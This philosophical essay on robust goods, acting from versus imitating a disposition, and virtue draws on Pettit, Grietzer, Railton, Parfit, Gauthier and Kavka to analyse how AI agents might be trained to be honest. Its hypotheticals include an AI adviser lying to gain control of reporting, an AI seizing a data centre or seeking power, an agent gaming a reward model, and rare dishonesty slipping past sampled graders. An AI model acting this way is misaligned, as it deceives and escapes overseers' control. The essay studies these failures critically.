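Philip Pettit argues in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) that friendship, honesty and respect depend on what people would do as well as on what they actually do. In *Restating the claims* (2018), he describes each of these as a benefit that someone provides *robustly*, meaning across a range of possible circumstances. An honest person would still have told the truth if lying had been more convenient, and a friend would still have helped if helping had been less pleasant.

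The range includes only situations in which the reason for giving the benefit still applies, nothing more important overrides it, and the person can act. For example, a friend who misses a birthday party because she is in hospital hasn't failed as a friend.

Suppose Anna would help Ben unless he lost his money, which has a 1% chance of happening. Clara would help him whether or not he had money, but she is too ill to help about 5% of the time. Ben can then expect help from Anna 99% of the time he needs it and from Clara only 95%. On Pettit's account, Clara could still be his friend but Anna couldn't, because Clara's illness excuses a failure to help and Ben's poverty doesn't. This remains true even if Ben stays rich all his life and Anna never lets him down.

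Pettit argues that it makes sense to care so much about a situation that will probably never arise, because people have different concerns about nature and about one another's choices. A vaccine is worth having because it makes an illness less likely. But people want the law to protect them even from neighbours who mean them no harm, because without it their safety depends on the neighbours' goodwill. Anna's help similarly depends on whether she still finds Ben worth the trouble, a calculation that a real friend doesn't make each time.

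Benjamin Ferguson objects that we value robustness because it leads to more acts of love and friendship, not because it protects us. Pettit replies that their views are closer than they look, because anyone who wants more acts of friendship wants more occasions on which people act from a friendly disposition. On either explanation, the disposition is part of the friendship. Pettit adds that the disposition need not last forever, so someone can be a true friend now even if the friendship ends next year.

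The disposition constitutes the outcome rather than causing it. Pettit compares this with immunity, which consists in having the right antibodies in one's blood and is not a later effect of having them. In the same way, someone who acts from love thereby gives robust care. No substitute, such as a passing mood or social pressure, could provide robust care, because the care would stop when the mood or pressure went away.

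In his review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Hurley doubts that robust benefits are enough for friendship. He imagines a stranger permanently conditioned, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to do him favours more reliably than his friends do. Hurley would value the favours but wouldn't think he had gained a friend, since friendship also involves mutual care, trust and intimacy. Pettit could reply that the stranger isn't responding to Hurley's needs as a friend would, but that is hard to maintain if the conditioning is thorough. The example seems to show that the disposition is necessary for friendship but not sufficient. It also suggests that training an agent to be unfailingly helpful wouldn't by itself make it anyone's friend.

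The word "trust" covers two outcomes, being trusted and being trusted rightly. A skilled swindler can achieve the first without being trustworthy, because it depends only on other people's beliefs or attitudes. The second also depends on what he would do with their savings, so he can't achieve it.

### Where the argument holds

These cases support a general argument:

1. Some outcomes consist partly in an agent's having a certain disposition or acting in a certain way.
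2. An agent that lacks the disposition, or doesn't act in that way, leaves out part of such an outcome.
3. So that agent doesn't bring the outcome about, whatever else it produces.

Only the first premise needs defending, and it has to be defended for one outcome at a time.

| Outcome | What an agent can get without the disposition or conduct | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|
| **Winning at golf** | The ball in the hole and a low recorded score | Yes, for keeping to the rules during the match |
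| **Friendship** | Favours and company | Yes, for a disposition to help that survives changes in circumstances |
| **Deserved trust** | Other people's confidence | Yes, for trustworthiness |
| **A bridge that stands** | The bridge | No |
| **A cured patient** | The cure | No |

A doctor who mixes up two bottles and hands over the right drug by accident still cures the patient. The patient may also have wanted a doctor who cared about her, but that is a separate outcome. A builder whose bridges stand on all sorts of ground must have some disposition that produces sound bridges, but the outcome doesn't determine which one. Perhaps nobody today could build a long suspension bridge without patience and care, but that would be a fact about engineering, which a new method could change. Aiming directly at some outcomes makes them harder to reach, but this is also a matter of cause and effect.

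Someone might object that redefining the outcome can make the argument hold for anything. "A bridge that stands and that an honest engineer built" requires an honest engineer, but only because of the extra words. A reasonable check is whether the person who wanted the outcome would still have it after learning how it came about. A driver who hears that a crook designed the bridge may worry about its safety, but if an inspection finds it sound, she has the bridge she wanted. If Ben learns that Anna's father has been paying her to be kind to him, he discovers that he never had the friend he thought he had, even though he received every favour.

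By this check, the date converter and the payroll program belong with the bridge. An agent could produce either one without the usual dispositions if it found another way to make the program work.

### Promoting honesty honestly

Peli Grietzer builds on MacIntyre's idea of a practice in *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. He defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions, in which actions that are good by those standards reliably lead to more good actions. His slogan is "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about honesty in this way tries to make herself and others more honest by honest means.

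Grietzer's main example is mathematics. He draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. An elegant proof may suggest new theorems, attract students and give people a better sense of what to work on next. Grietzer turns this into a requirement that he calls the *material efficacy condition*. Among the actions that belong to a practice, those that are best by its standards must also be roughly the best at producing more excellent actions later.

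The condition applies only in ordinary circumstances. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematical research once the mathematician Jacob Lurie had done some long division by hand, the division would help mathematics enormously without being excellent mathematics. The condition also compares only actions within the practice. An aspiring actor could become President of the United States and then use the fame to work with great directors. Or she could start in a regional theatre, act well, and attract better directors who teach her to act even better. Acting satisfies the condition because the second route works, even if the first would sometimes work faster.

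Some qualities don't satisfy it. If generosity meant giving away as much money as possible today, the most generous act would leave nothing to give tomorrow. A more sensible standard that allowed for earning and saving might do better.

Grietzer presents practices as an alternative to giving AI systems goals or rules. An AI whose goal is to be as transparent as possible over its lifetime might seize power to stop people from making it less transparent. A rule such as "never lie" might be too weak, because a capable system could find ways around it. Grietzer wants an agent that tries to stay transparent but won't deceive anyone to do so.

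He describes such an agent with a function that has two parts. For honesty, it can be written as

*U*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) + *F*(*a*)

where *P* is the value of how honest act *a* is, and *F* is the value of the honesty expected in the agent's later acts if it does *a*. Both parts have an upper limit, and the limit on *F* is lower. Let *P* range from 0 to 10 and *F* from 0 to 3. These limits and the scores that follow are invented.

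Suppose an AI adviser has found mistakes in a report, and its employer asks about them. It can give a full answer. It can list the mistakes but leave out who made one of them, so that staff keep telling it about their errors and it can report them accurately in future. Or it can say there are no mistakes, hoping the employer will put it in charge of all reporting and so give it thousands of chances to be honest.

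| Act | Present honesty (at most 10) | Future honesty (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 9 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Answer that leaves out a name | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Denial | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The adviser leaves out the name because doing so loses 1 point for present honesty but gains 1.5 for future honesty. It won't deny the mistakes, however much future honesty the denial would lead to, because future honesty can add at most 3 points. The full answer scores 10.5 in total, so as long as that answer is available, the adviser won't choose any act that scores below 10.5 − 3 = 7.5 for present honesty.

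An agent that added up honest acts would behave differently. Suppose the full answer led to 500 later acts worth 9 points each, and the denial led to 1,000. The totals would be 4,509 for the full answer and 9,001 for the denial, so the agent would lie.

However, the function doesn't rule out every serious lie. Suppose the frankest answer that a confidentiality rule allows is a vague hint, worth 3 points, and giving it would end the adviser's job and any chance of future honesty. A lie worth 1 point would let the adviser stay and earn 3 more points for future honesty, so the lie wins by 4 to 3. A designer could prevent this by cutting all the future scores to a third, which reduces the lie's total to 2. But the full answer would then score 9.5 and the answer that leaves out a name would score 9, so the adviser would no longer leave out the name, a modest concession that the function was meant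 to allow. The limits determine how much dishonesty the agent will accept for the sake of later honesty, and Grietzer's theory doesn't specify where to set them.

He expects such conflicts to be rare when the efficacy condition holds, because honest acts will usually promote honesty too. This is plausible for people who deal with one another repeatedly, but less certain for an agent that talks to each customer once, unless news of its conduct spreads or its honest answers strengthen its own disposition to honesty.

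One reader commented on *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, an earlier forum post by Grietzer, that "promote x x-ingly" was circular. Grietzer answered by pointing to the two-part function. That function isn't circular once each act has an honesty rating, but something has to supply the ratings. Grietzer suggests that a reward model, probably based on a language model, could provide the first ones, and that developers could improve the reward model over several rounds of training. An agent might then learn to do whatever the reward model rates as honest, which is specification gaming. Grietzer also says in the post that he doesn't know whether ordinary reinforcement of honest-looking acts would produce an agent with this two-part structure.

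### Writing the manner into the specification

Designers might reply that they can specify the manner as well. If winning includes keeping to the rules, they can score legal wins instead of recorded ones. Suits's character Jones describes his goal this way. Another character, Smith, wants to travel from A to C to hear a concert, and can't understand why a rule forbids going through B, the quickest way. Jones supports the rule. He doesn't care much about being at C, because his goal is to get from A to C *without going through B*, and to do it before Robinson does.

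Grietzer accepts that one can always describe an agent as maximising something, even an agent devoted to a practice, though the function may look unnatural. His own two-part function is an example. So the reply is correct in principle, but it doesn't refute the argument, because if the specification includes the right disposition, only an agent with that disposition can satisfy it.

Designers can also easily specify the manner wrongly. Suppose they reward an agent for the total number of honest statements that it and everyone else make. If one lie would prevent five lies by other people, this reward favours telling it. Hurley raises a similar problem for Pettit, who tries to combine friendship and honesty with the view that right actions are those that promote the best outcomes. Pettit compares a moral agent to a cowboy who lets his cattle wander and steps in only when one goes astray. The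 agent normally acts from honesty and considers the wider good only when something seems wrong. Hurley objects that someone who sets honesty aside whenever a lie would produce more honesty overall isn't honest. Andrić (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, also criticises Pettit's attempt to build these goods into a theory of valuable outcomes.

Grietzer's function partly avoids this problem because it scores the agent's present act separately and gives it more weight. Designers who want an honest agent therefore have to specify how honest the agent itself should be now, as well as how much honesty there should be in the future.

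Even a correct description is useful for training only if a grader can tell whether the agent meets it. This is feasible for chess, where a server can refuse illegal moves and keep the official record where players can't alter it, so a model could get a recorded win only by actually winning. The model might still be disposed to alter the board on a less secure server, but winning this game doesn't depend on whether it has that disposition.

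Honesty is harder to check because it depends on situations that may not arise. Suppose an agent tells the truth except in one kind of situation, which comes up in one conversation out of 10,000. If a grader samples 1,000 conversations at random, the chance that at least one of them contains that situation is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

so the grader will usually see perfect honesty. On Pettit's account, the rare situation matters as much as the common ones. Graders can create rare situations on purpose, but only if they think of them. *Aligning to Virtues*, a forum post in favour of giving AI systems virtues, acknowledges a related difficulty. Virtues leave a system more freedom in how it makes decisions, so it is harder to tell whether the training has worked.

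Judging how an outcome was reached may also take experience. If MacIntyre is right that only people who have played chess can recognise its internal goods, a grader without that experience could count legal wins but couldn't score strategic imagination. A grader could still learn to imitate the judgements of experienced players, but an agent might then find moves that the grader rates highly and the players would not.

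### Which actions count as mathematics?

Grietzer's proposal requires a way to tell which actions belong to a practice. He asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines to help her work. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for new papers or, in his most extreme example, use up the Earth's resources for computing power.

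These decisions can determine what the agent does. Suppose an AI mathematician uses a two-part function with the same limits as the adviser's. Working on a proof scores 8 for present excellence and 1 for future excellence, a total of 9. Seizing a data centre would allow much more mathematics later, so it scores the full 3 for the future. If it doesn't count as mathematics, it scores 0 for the present and 3 in total. If it counts as a step in producing an excellent proof, it might score 8 for the present and 11 in total, and the agent would seize the data centre.

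Grietzer concedes that this is a difficulty, though he thinks questions about boundaries are complex rather than meaningless. He suggests that a practice has a natural unity that separates its own development from outside help, and that outside help can be a practice too, as when a couples' therapist supports a relationship without being part of it. But he sees that this doesn't solve the problem, because a therapist AI on Mars might look after one couple's marriage impeccably and still consume the Earth to become a better therapist for them.

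Grietzer's solution is to add virtues that apply to everything an agent does, such as kindness and honesty. Consuming the Earth is plainly unkind, whether or not it counts as therapy. This avoids having to decide where therapy ends, but it relies more on the ratings. Grietzer acknowledges that it also depends more on how the agent balances present and future, because kindness doesn't belong to a particular field that would limit what the agent considers doing.

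A reader who commented on Grietzer's essay on Substack also worried that designers who impose human virtues on a machine seem to break the principle that a practice should develop by its own standards. The reader thought Grietzer should explain what excellence would be for a machine and why it would resemble human virtue. But designers can want a machine to deal honestly with people without knowing what excellence it would develop by itself. The reader similarly concluded that human virtues are the best substitute available for now.

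Games have clearer boundaries than mathematics or kindness because most of their rules are written down. Even so, organisers have to decide whether a player may study with a computer before a match, and they may have to decide again when a new device appears. They can consult players who already have a sense of what would spoil the game. Designers who wanted an AI to practise mathematics could likewise ask mathematicians about unfamiliar cases, but they would have to ask before the agent acted on its own answer.

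## Outcomes that suffer when aimed at directly

Being a friend partly means being disposed to help, so an agent without that disposition can't be a friend. Caring about other things isn't part of what happiness is, but people who care about little besides happiness seem to end up with less of it, because wanting happiness too directly can interfere with what causes it.

### The paradox of hedonism

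Henry Sidgwick argues in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too dominant, which he calls the fundamental paradox of hedonism. This is a difficulty for the egoistic hedonist, who treats his own pleasure as the only thing ultimately worth pursuing. Much of the pleasure in life comes from pursuing things, and people enjoy a pursuit most when they want the thing itself. Before a game starts, for example, an ordinary player doesn't care about winning. He wants the excitement of the contest, but he can't fully enjoy it without a temporary desire to win, which the contest arouses in him. If he kept his mind on his own enjoyment, he would enjoy the game less. Sidgwick makes similar claims about study, art and benevolence.

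Sidgwick sees hardly any sign of the paradox in passive pleasures of the senses. A glutton who thinks constantly about the pleasure of eating still gets hungry, so he keeps the appetite his pleasure depends on. In active pursuits, Sidgwick thinks people normally alternate between pursuing things and considering their own happiness, and that trouble starts when their own happiness takes up too much of their attention. He concludes that egoistic hedonism is "practically self-limiting" but not futile. A sensible hedonist puts happiness out of sight to some extent.

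An invented formula illustrates this. Let *x* be the share of her attention that a woman gives to her own enjoyment. Some of this attention helps her choose what to do, but all of it makes her less absorbed in doing it. Suppose that

enjoyment = (1 + 3*x*)(1 − *x*)

Her enjoyment is 1 if she never thinks about it, rises to 4/3 when *x* is a third, and falls to 0 when she thinks about nothing else. Once *x* passes two thirds, she would do better not to think about her enjoyment at all.

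Sidgwick's evidence is introspection and common experience. It supports a generalisation about people, which may not hold for a mind that could monitor its own enjoyment without becoming distracted.

### States that come only as by-products

In *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, a chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster makes the stronger claim that some mental and social states can come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends. Trying to bring these states about prevents them. One of his examples is spontaneity. People who try to be spontaneous watch what they are doing, which stops them from being spontaneous. Elster calls such attempts "excess of will" and considers them a form of hubris. They are tempting because many of these states are useful or desirable.

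Falling asleep doesn't fit the strict definition. Trying hard to sleep keeps people awake, but a woman who takes a sleeping pill brings sleep about on purpose. Spontaneity may not fit either. Suppose a shy man takes dancing lessons for a year so that he will stop thinking about his feet, and they work. Elster could say that the man intentionally brought about only the lessons and that the spontaneity was a by-product. However, he took the lessons in order to become spontaneous, and they worked in the way he expected, which is ordinarily enough for bringing something about intentionally.

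The claim is more convincing if it is limited to attempts still under way when the state would have to occur. It then allows for an indirect route, in which an agent that wants the outcome first acquires whatever disposition produces it.

### Becoming a loyal friend in order to be happy

Sidgwick thought the indirect route was open to almost everyone. Even a man who began by caring only about his own pleasure could come to care about some other end by working hard at it. People often do this by accident, when they become so attached to a means that they sacrifice the original goal to it. Sidgwick also cites the philosopher Francis Hutcheson's view that people can't produce benevolent feelings at will but can cultivate them for the pleasure they bring. The result is still a desire to do good to others for their own sake, even if it began in self-interest.

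Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He does so and plays better. He also comes to play more for the game's own sake, so he enjoys something like MacIntyre's internal goods as well as the wins. He still wants to win and doesn't need to hide this from himself, and he would have given up the experiment if his play hadn't improved.

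Railton then describes a *sophisticated hedonist*, who wants the happiest life he can have but doesn't insist on making decisions by asking what would make him happy. He might notice that many happy people are loyal to their friends. He then has to work out how to become a loyal friend, because merely seeming loyal isn't what makes those people happy. If he succeeds, he will often act for his friends' sake with no thought of his own happiness. But his motives still meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition, which is that he wouldn't act as he does if it weren't compatible with leading the happiest life available to him.

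Railton is mainly interested in consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. A *sophisticated consequentialist* wants to live in whatever way does the most good, and accepts that this may mean not always calculating consequences. Railton's example is Juan, who looks after his wife Linda because he loves her, but would seek a different life if he thought his own was morally indefensible. Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she sounds depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He knows the fare would have done more good if he had given it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village.

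Railton says Juan's trip was the wrong act, but Juan may still have the right character. Suppose the trip does 2 units of good and the well would have done 5, so he does 3 units less good that week because of his devotion. If a less devoted Juan would have become cynical and done 20 units less good over the year, Juan should stay as he is, even though his devotion will sometimes lead him to do less good than he could.

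Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that this doesn't solve the problem consequentialists have with friendship. The conditions that govern a relationship help determine what sort of relationship it is, so Juan's having the right motives from day to day isn't enough if a commitment to the best consequences governs his marriage in the background. Railton's paper contains part of an answer. All real commitments depend on something, and someone can value both a spouse and a child for their own sakes even though one would have to come second in a conflict. This answer is strongest when a spouse could accept the condition. Linda might not mind that Juan would leave if she became a murderer, but she might well mind that he would leave if the time he spends with her could do slightly more good elsewhere.

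### When it is better to want something else

The indirect route can require an agent to give up the original aim entirely. Railton concedes that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life for the sake of something else. If so, a sophisticated hedonist has a reason to stop being any kind of hedonist. Railton also imagines an all-knowing demon who inflicts terrible punishments on humanity to the extent that people don't follow Kant's moral theory, which doesn't judge acts by their results. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory.

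Some people believe that the highest happiness comes only to those who are willing to give up their own happiness completely. Sidgwick doesn't think a person can give up self-love out of self-love, so he admits that a rational egoist must go without this happiness. He adds that it is too rare to matter much.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, examines what follows if someone would be better off with other motives. His main case is the self-interest theory, on which each person's one ultimate rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. He calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* if a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will, on the whole, achieve them less well. This could happen through incompetence, as when a thief keeps misjudging whether the police will catch him, but Parfit sets such cases aside because they show no fault in the theory.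 He focuses on people who are "never self-denying", meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for them, and who are worse off for having that disposition even if they never make a mistake.

One of Derek Parfit's examples is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. This makes her work rewarding, but it also leads her to work until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But perhaps she would work less only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. If happiness is what makes a life go well, Kate is better off with a desire that regularly makes her do what is worse for her.

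Parfit argues that the self-interest theory doesn't fail in its own terms. The theory implies that being never self-denying is the most rational disposition, but the aim it gives each person is a life that goes well, not that disposition. So if Kate could choose between becoming never self-denying and keeping her current disposition, the theory implies that she should keep her current one, even though it sometimes makes her act irrationally. According to Adams (1989), Parfit thinks that consequentialism is probably also indirectly self-defeating when everyone follows it, but that it doesn't fail in its own terms either.

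### What the strategy requires

An agent that wants an outcome can therefore acquire the missing disposition as a means, but only if it meets three conditions:

1. It can see that it lacks the disposition.
2. It can change itself.
3. It will keep the disposition when breaking with it would pay.

The tennis player met the first condition when he realised his obsession with winning was spoiling his play, but people don't always notice what is missing so easily. Railton describes another husband, John, who looks after his wife because he knows her needs best and thinks people should help where they are well placed to. John seems a model husband and isn't unhappy. Railton thinks John is estranged from his wife and his own affections, but says a person can be estranged in this way without noticing it. John may therefore never try to change.

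As for the second condition, Parfit says that people can change their motives by forming habits, changing jobs, moving house, reading certain books or having children. Most of these methods are slow, and none lets a person change one motive and leave the rest alone. Kate would like to stop working at six o'clock and still care about her books just as much, but that may not be possible for her.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because an agent that adopted the disposition for its benefits must keep to it even when doing so isn't beneficial.

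### The constrained maximiser

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) addresses this problem for promises. Suppose two farmers agree to help with each other's harvest. If both keep the agreement, each gains 3. If both break it, each gains 1. If only one keeps it, that farmer gains 0 and the other gains 4. Each farmer does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But if both reason this way, each gains 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

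Gauthier's solution is for people to become *constrained maximisers*. As Stephen Darwall states the theory, a person should keep any mutually beneficial agreement she can make in a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise do whatever is best for herself. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, adds that she cooperates only with people who share this disposition. Others will then make agreements with her that they wouldn't make with someone they expected to cheat.

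A farmer might do even better by pretending to be a constrained maximiser. Gauthier replies that people are too "translucent" for this, meaning that others can often, though not always, tell what they intend. Let *t* be the chance that others see through a pretender and refuse to deal with him, which leaves him with 1. Suppose that everyone else is a constrained maximiser and that they always recognise one another. Each of them earns 3, while the pretender earns an average of

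*t* × 1 + (1 − *t*) × 4 = 4 − 3*t*

This is less than 3 only if *t* is above 1/3. If half of the others are pretenders too, a constrained maximiser will sometimes trust the wrong person, and *t* must be above 1/2 for sincerity to be the better policy. So the case for sincerity depends on how well people can read one another. Railton doubts that behaving morally is generally more profitable than a cunning mixture of keeping and breaking the rules.

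In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit objects that even if others can see a person's intentions perfectly, Gauthier has shown at most that trustworthiness is useful while she is negotiating. Once the other farmer has brought in her harvest, she might gain by losing her trustworthiness just long enough to break her promise quickly and in secret. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had already given an example of why this matters. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and he promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home. He can't lie convincingly, and he knows that once he is home, paying will be worse for him. So he can't promise sincerely, the driver doesn't believe him, and he spends the night in the desert.

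Gauthier holds that if a disposition is worth having, acting on it is rational even when the act itself makes the person worse off. In Parfit's counterexample, two people on a desert island can't hide anything from each other. One threatens to set off a bomb whenever he wants something, so the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit finds it hard to believe that keeping the coconut would be rational merely because ignoring threats was a good policy to adopt. Gauthier could say instead that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still useful. But then breaking the secret promise would also be rational, which he wanted to rule out.

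Parfit's objection is persuasive about rationality, but the indirect strategy requires only that the agent will actually perform the later acts, not that those acts be rational. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* points out that Gauthier doesn't specify how people would adopt a disposition that constrains their later choices, and this gap is more serious for this purpose.

### The toxin puzzle

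Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, tests whether someone can adopt such a disposition just by seeing that it would benefit them. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m. tomorrow. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. You would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars.

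Kavka follows your reasoning through the evening:

1. You plan to collect the money and not drink. But then you won't intend to drink at midnight, so you won't get the money.
2. You decide that you will really drink the toxin, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness.
3. You realise that by 10 a.m. the money will either be in your account or not, and that drinking in the afternoon can't change this. You will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
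4. You decide to intend to drink tonight and change your mind tomorrow. But someone who plans to change her mind doesn't have the intention. At most, she intends to intend.
5. You think of forcing yourself, for example by signing away all your assets to the political party you like least if you don't drink. The contract forbids this, and it also forbids hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts.

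Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, a figure that isn't Kavka's. The results are then as follows.

| | Drink the toxin | Don't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended to drink at midnight** | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Didn't intend to drink** | −$10,000 | $0 |

Intending at midnight to drink the toxin makes you a million dollars better off whether or not you drink it, and not drinking it in the afternoon makes you $10,000 better off whether or not you had the intention. The best result is to intend to drink and then not do it, but you can't plan on that. Someone who reliably does what she has resolved to do ends up with $990,000, and someone who always does what is best at the time ends up with nothing. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the optimal course of action and concluded that this course is irrational, so a rational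 player can't follow it.

Kavka explains that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting, which are features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. The million dollars gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He compares intentions to beliefs, because people can't form either just because having it would be useful.

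He mentions one kind of person who might succeed, someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself. She could promise herself to drink and would then have a reason to do it in the afternoon. So you need a disposition that already matters to you apart from the money, and one evening is probably too short to acquire it.

Even with years to prepare, an agent might fail the third condition. Suppose you trained yourself to keep your resolutions only to win the million, and the billionaire will never make the offer again. By the afternoon the disposition can earn you nothing more and would cost you $10,000. If you were someone who drops any disposition as soon as it stops benefiting you, you would drop this one before drinking. You would expect this at midnight, so you would fail to form the intention to drink. Railton's counterfactual condition would have the same result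 if applied strictly and at every moment. Railton doesn't apply it that way, since he says commitments can be conditional without being open to constant reassessment.

The disposition could survive the afternoon if it remained useful. If the billionaire came back every month, keeping your resolutions would earn you $990,000 each time. It could also survive because it changed too slowly to be lost by then, or because you had come to care about keeping your resolutions, as the tennis player came to care about tennis. The toxin puzzle is harder in this last respect than most of the cases Sidgwick and Railton discuss, because there is nothing to like about drinking a toxin. But Juan has a reason to visit Linda that doesn't depend on the general good, and a stranded driver who cared about keeping his word to his rescuer would have a reason to pay once he was home. An agent can meet the third condition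 more easily if acquiring the disposition also gives it something new to want.

### Having a disposition and imitating it

Two shopkeepers want to make money and know that customers value honesty. One works out each day whether honesty pays, and has found that it always does. The other decided years ago that she would do better as an honest person, and by now she dislikes cheating people. Their customers may never see a difference, but the two would act differently in the following situations, provided that both know the facts.

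| Situation | Imitates honesty while it pays | Became honest because it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating would cost more in lost business than it gained | Doesn't cheat | Doesn't cheat |
| She can cheat one customer with no risk of discovery | Cheats | Doesn't cheat |
| She is closing the shop tomorrow and leaving the country | Cheats | Doesn't cheat |
| Honest shops have been losing money for years | Starts cheating at once | Stays honest for now, but may sell the shop or gradually change |

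The second and third rows are the most useful, because in them honesty on that particular occasion brings no reward and there is no time for a change of character. They have the same structure as the afternoon in the toxin puzzle. The shopkeeper must believe that nobody will find out, since an imitator who suspected that the customer was an inspector would be honest too.

A single failure doesn't prove that someone was only imitating. Railton points out that a commitment to something for its own sake needn't override everything else, so an honest shopkeeper might cheat once to pay for her child's operation. A test of her honesty should therefore involve small sums. If she would cheat a stranger out of five dollars whenever it was safe, it is hard to say that she has become honest. If she wouldn't, she seems to have an honest disposition, although she acquired it for money. Whether that disposition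 is a virtue depends on whether virtue needs a good motive.

How far imitation can replace the disposition depends on how the outcome comes about. The shopkeeper's profits depend on what customers believe, so a good enough imitation will earn them. The farmers' agreements also depend on what each believes about the other, which is why Gauthier needs people to be translucent. But Kate enjoys her work because she cares about her books, and the tennis player concentrates better because the game absorbs him. Pretending would give neither of them that benefit, even if it fooled everyone else.

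## Acting as virtue requires and acting from virtue

The shopkeeper who became honest because it was profitable now refuses to cheat even when she could do so safely. Philosophers disagree about what it would take for her to have the virtue of honesty. Some think having a virtue depends partly on why someone acts, while others think it depends only on a trait's effects. The same disagreement applies to an AI agent that gives honest answers because a grader rewards them.

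### Aristotle's three conditions

Aristotle holds in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts. He then raises the puzzle that someone who does just acts seems to be just already, as someone who follows the rules of grammar seems to be a grammarian. He answers that following the rules isn't enough even in grammar. A person can write a correct sentence by chance or because somebody else suggested it, and he is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar.

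Virtue requires more than a skill does. The products of a craft have their goodness in themselves, so a sound house is a good house whoever built it. But an act can be the one a just person would do without being done justly. For that, the person who does it must meet three conditions:

1. He has knowledge.
2. He chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. He acts from a firm and unchangeable character.

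For example, a man who hands in a lost coat without knowing there is a wallet in the pocket fails the first condition. A man who returns the wallet for the reward fails the second. A man who returns it on a generous impulse, but would keep it on most other days, fails the third. All three did what a just person would do. Aristotle says that a craft requires only knowledge, while for virtue knowledge counts for little and the other two conditions count for everything.

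An AI agent may give a customer a true answer whatever its motives are, but it has acted honestly only if it also meets the conditions for acting from virtue.

The shopkeeper may well meet them. Aristotle treats pleasure and pain as signs of character, so a man who gladly abstains from a pleasure is temperate, while one who resents abstaining is self-indulgent. The shopkeeper now dislikes cheating people, which suggests that she is no longer honest just for the money. Her original motive needn't matter, because on Aristotle's account everyone does just acts before becoming just.

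### Kant's merchant

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because it is good for his business. Kant concludes that the merchant treats his customers honestly but acts from self-interest, not from duty or fondness for them, so his conduct is correct but has no moral worth. Velleman contrasts him with a shopkeeper who would like to shortchange his customers and refrains solely because it is forbidden. Kant thinks the shopkeeper's act does have moral worth.

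Kant and Aristotle would disagree about the shopkeeper who has come to dislike cheating. Kant imagines a kind man whose grief has ended his sympathy for others, but who still helps them because it is his duty. Kant says the man's help has real moral worth only then. If distaste is all that keeps the shopkeeper from cheating, Kant would think her honesty deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem. Aristotle would take her distaste as a sign that she has become honest.

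Kant also has a practical reason for caring about motives. He says that good conduct without the moral motive is "contingent and precarious", because other motives will sometimes lead to right acts but more often to wrong ones. His example partly supports this. He says that prudent merchants keep fixed prices where there is a lot of trade. In a village where a stranger passes through once a year, a prudent merchant might overcharge him.

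### Virtue as a trait with good effects

In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), Julia Driver argues that a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. The trait may sometimes do harm, as long as it does more good than harm in the actual world. Good motives usually help, but they aren't part of the definition. Driver relies partly on what she calls virtues of ignorance. Modesty, for example, seems to be a virtue even though a modest person may underestimate what she has achieved. If so, a virtue doesn't always require an accurate view of the facts.

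Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) defends a view closer to Aristotle's. For Hursthouse, an honest person reliably tells the truth, does so for the right reasons, and has the practical wisdom to judge what honesty calls for in a particular situation.

Driver tests her own account on an invented species, the Mutors (discussed in Hartman 2015, *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*). Mutor children live twice as long if someone beats them when they are exactly 5.57 years old. A few adult Mutors have an intense desire to beat children of that age, and do it only because they enjoy it. Other Mutors bring their children to them. On Driver's definition, the desire to beat these children is part of a virtue.

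Driver admits that the beaters' trait doesn't seem to be a virtue. She thinks this intuition is misleading because good motives and good effects nearly always go together in humans, and we carry that association over to the Mutors. She also compares the beaters to a doctor who cares only about his income but gives excellent vaccinations, so parents will choose him anyway.

Hartman replies that the doctor's case raises the same doubt as the beaters' case, so it can't settle it. People may value a trait without thinking it a moral virtue. Driver herself imagines someone who smells so good that quarrels die down whenever he enters a room, and she denies that his smell is a moral virtue, since it isn't psychological.

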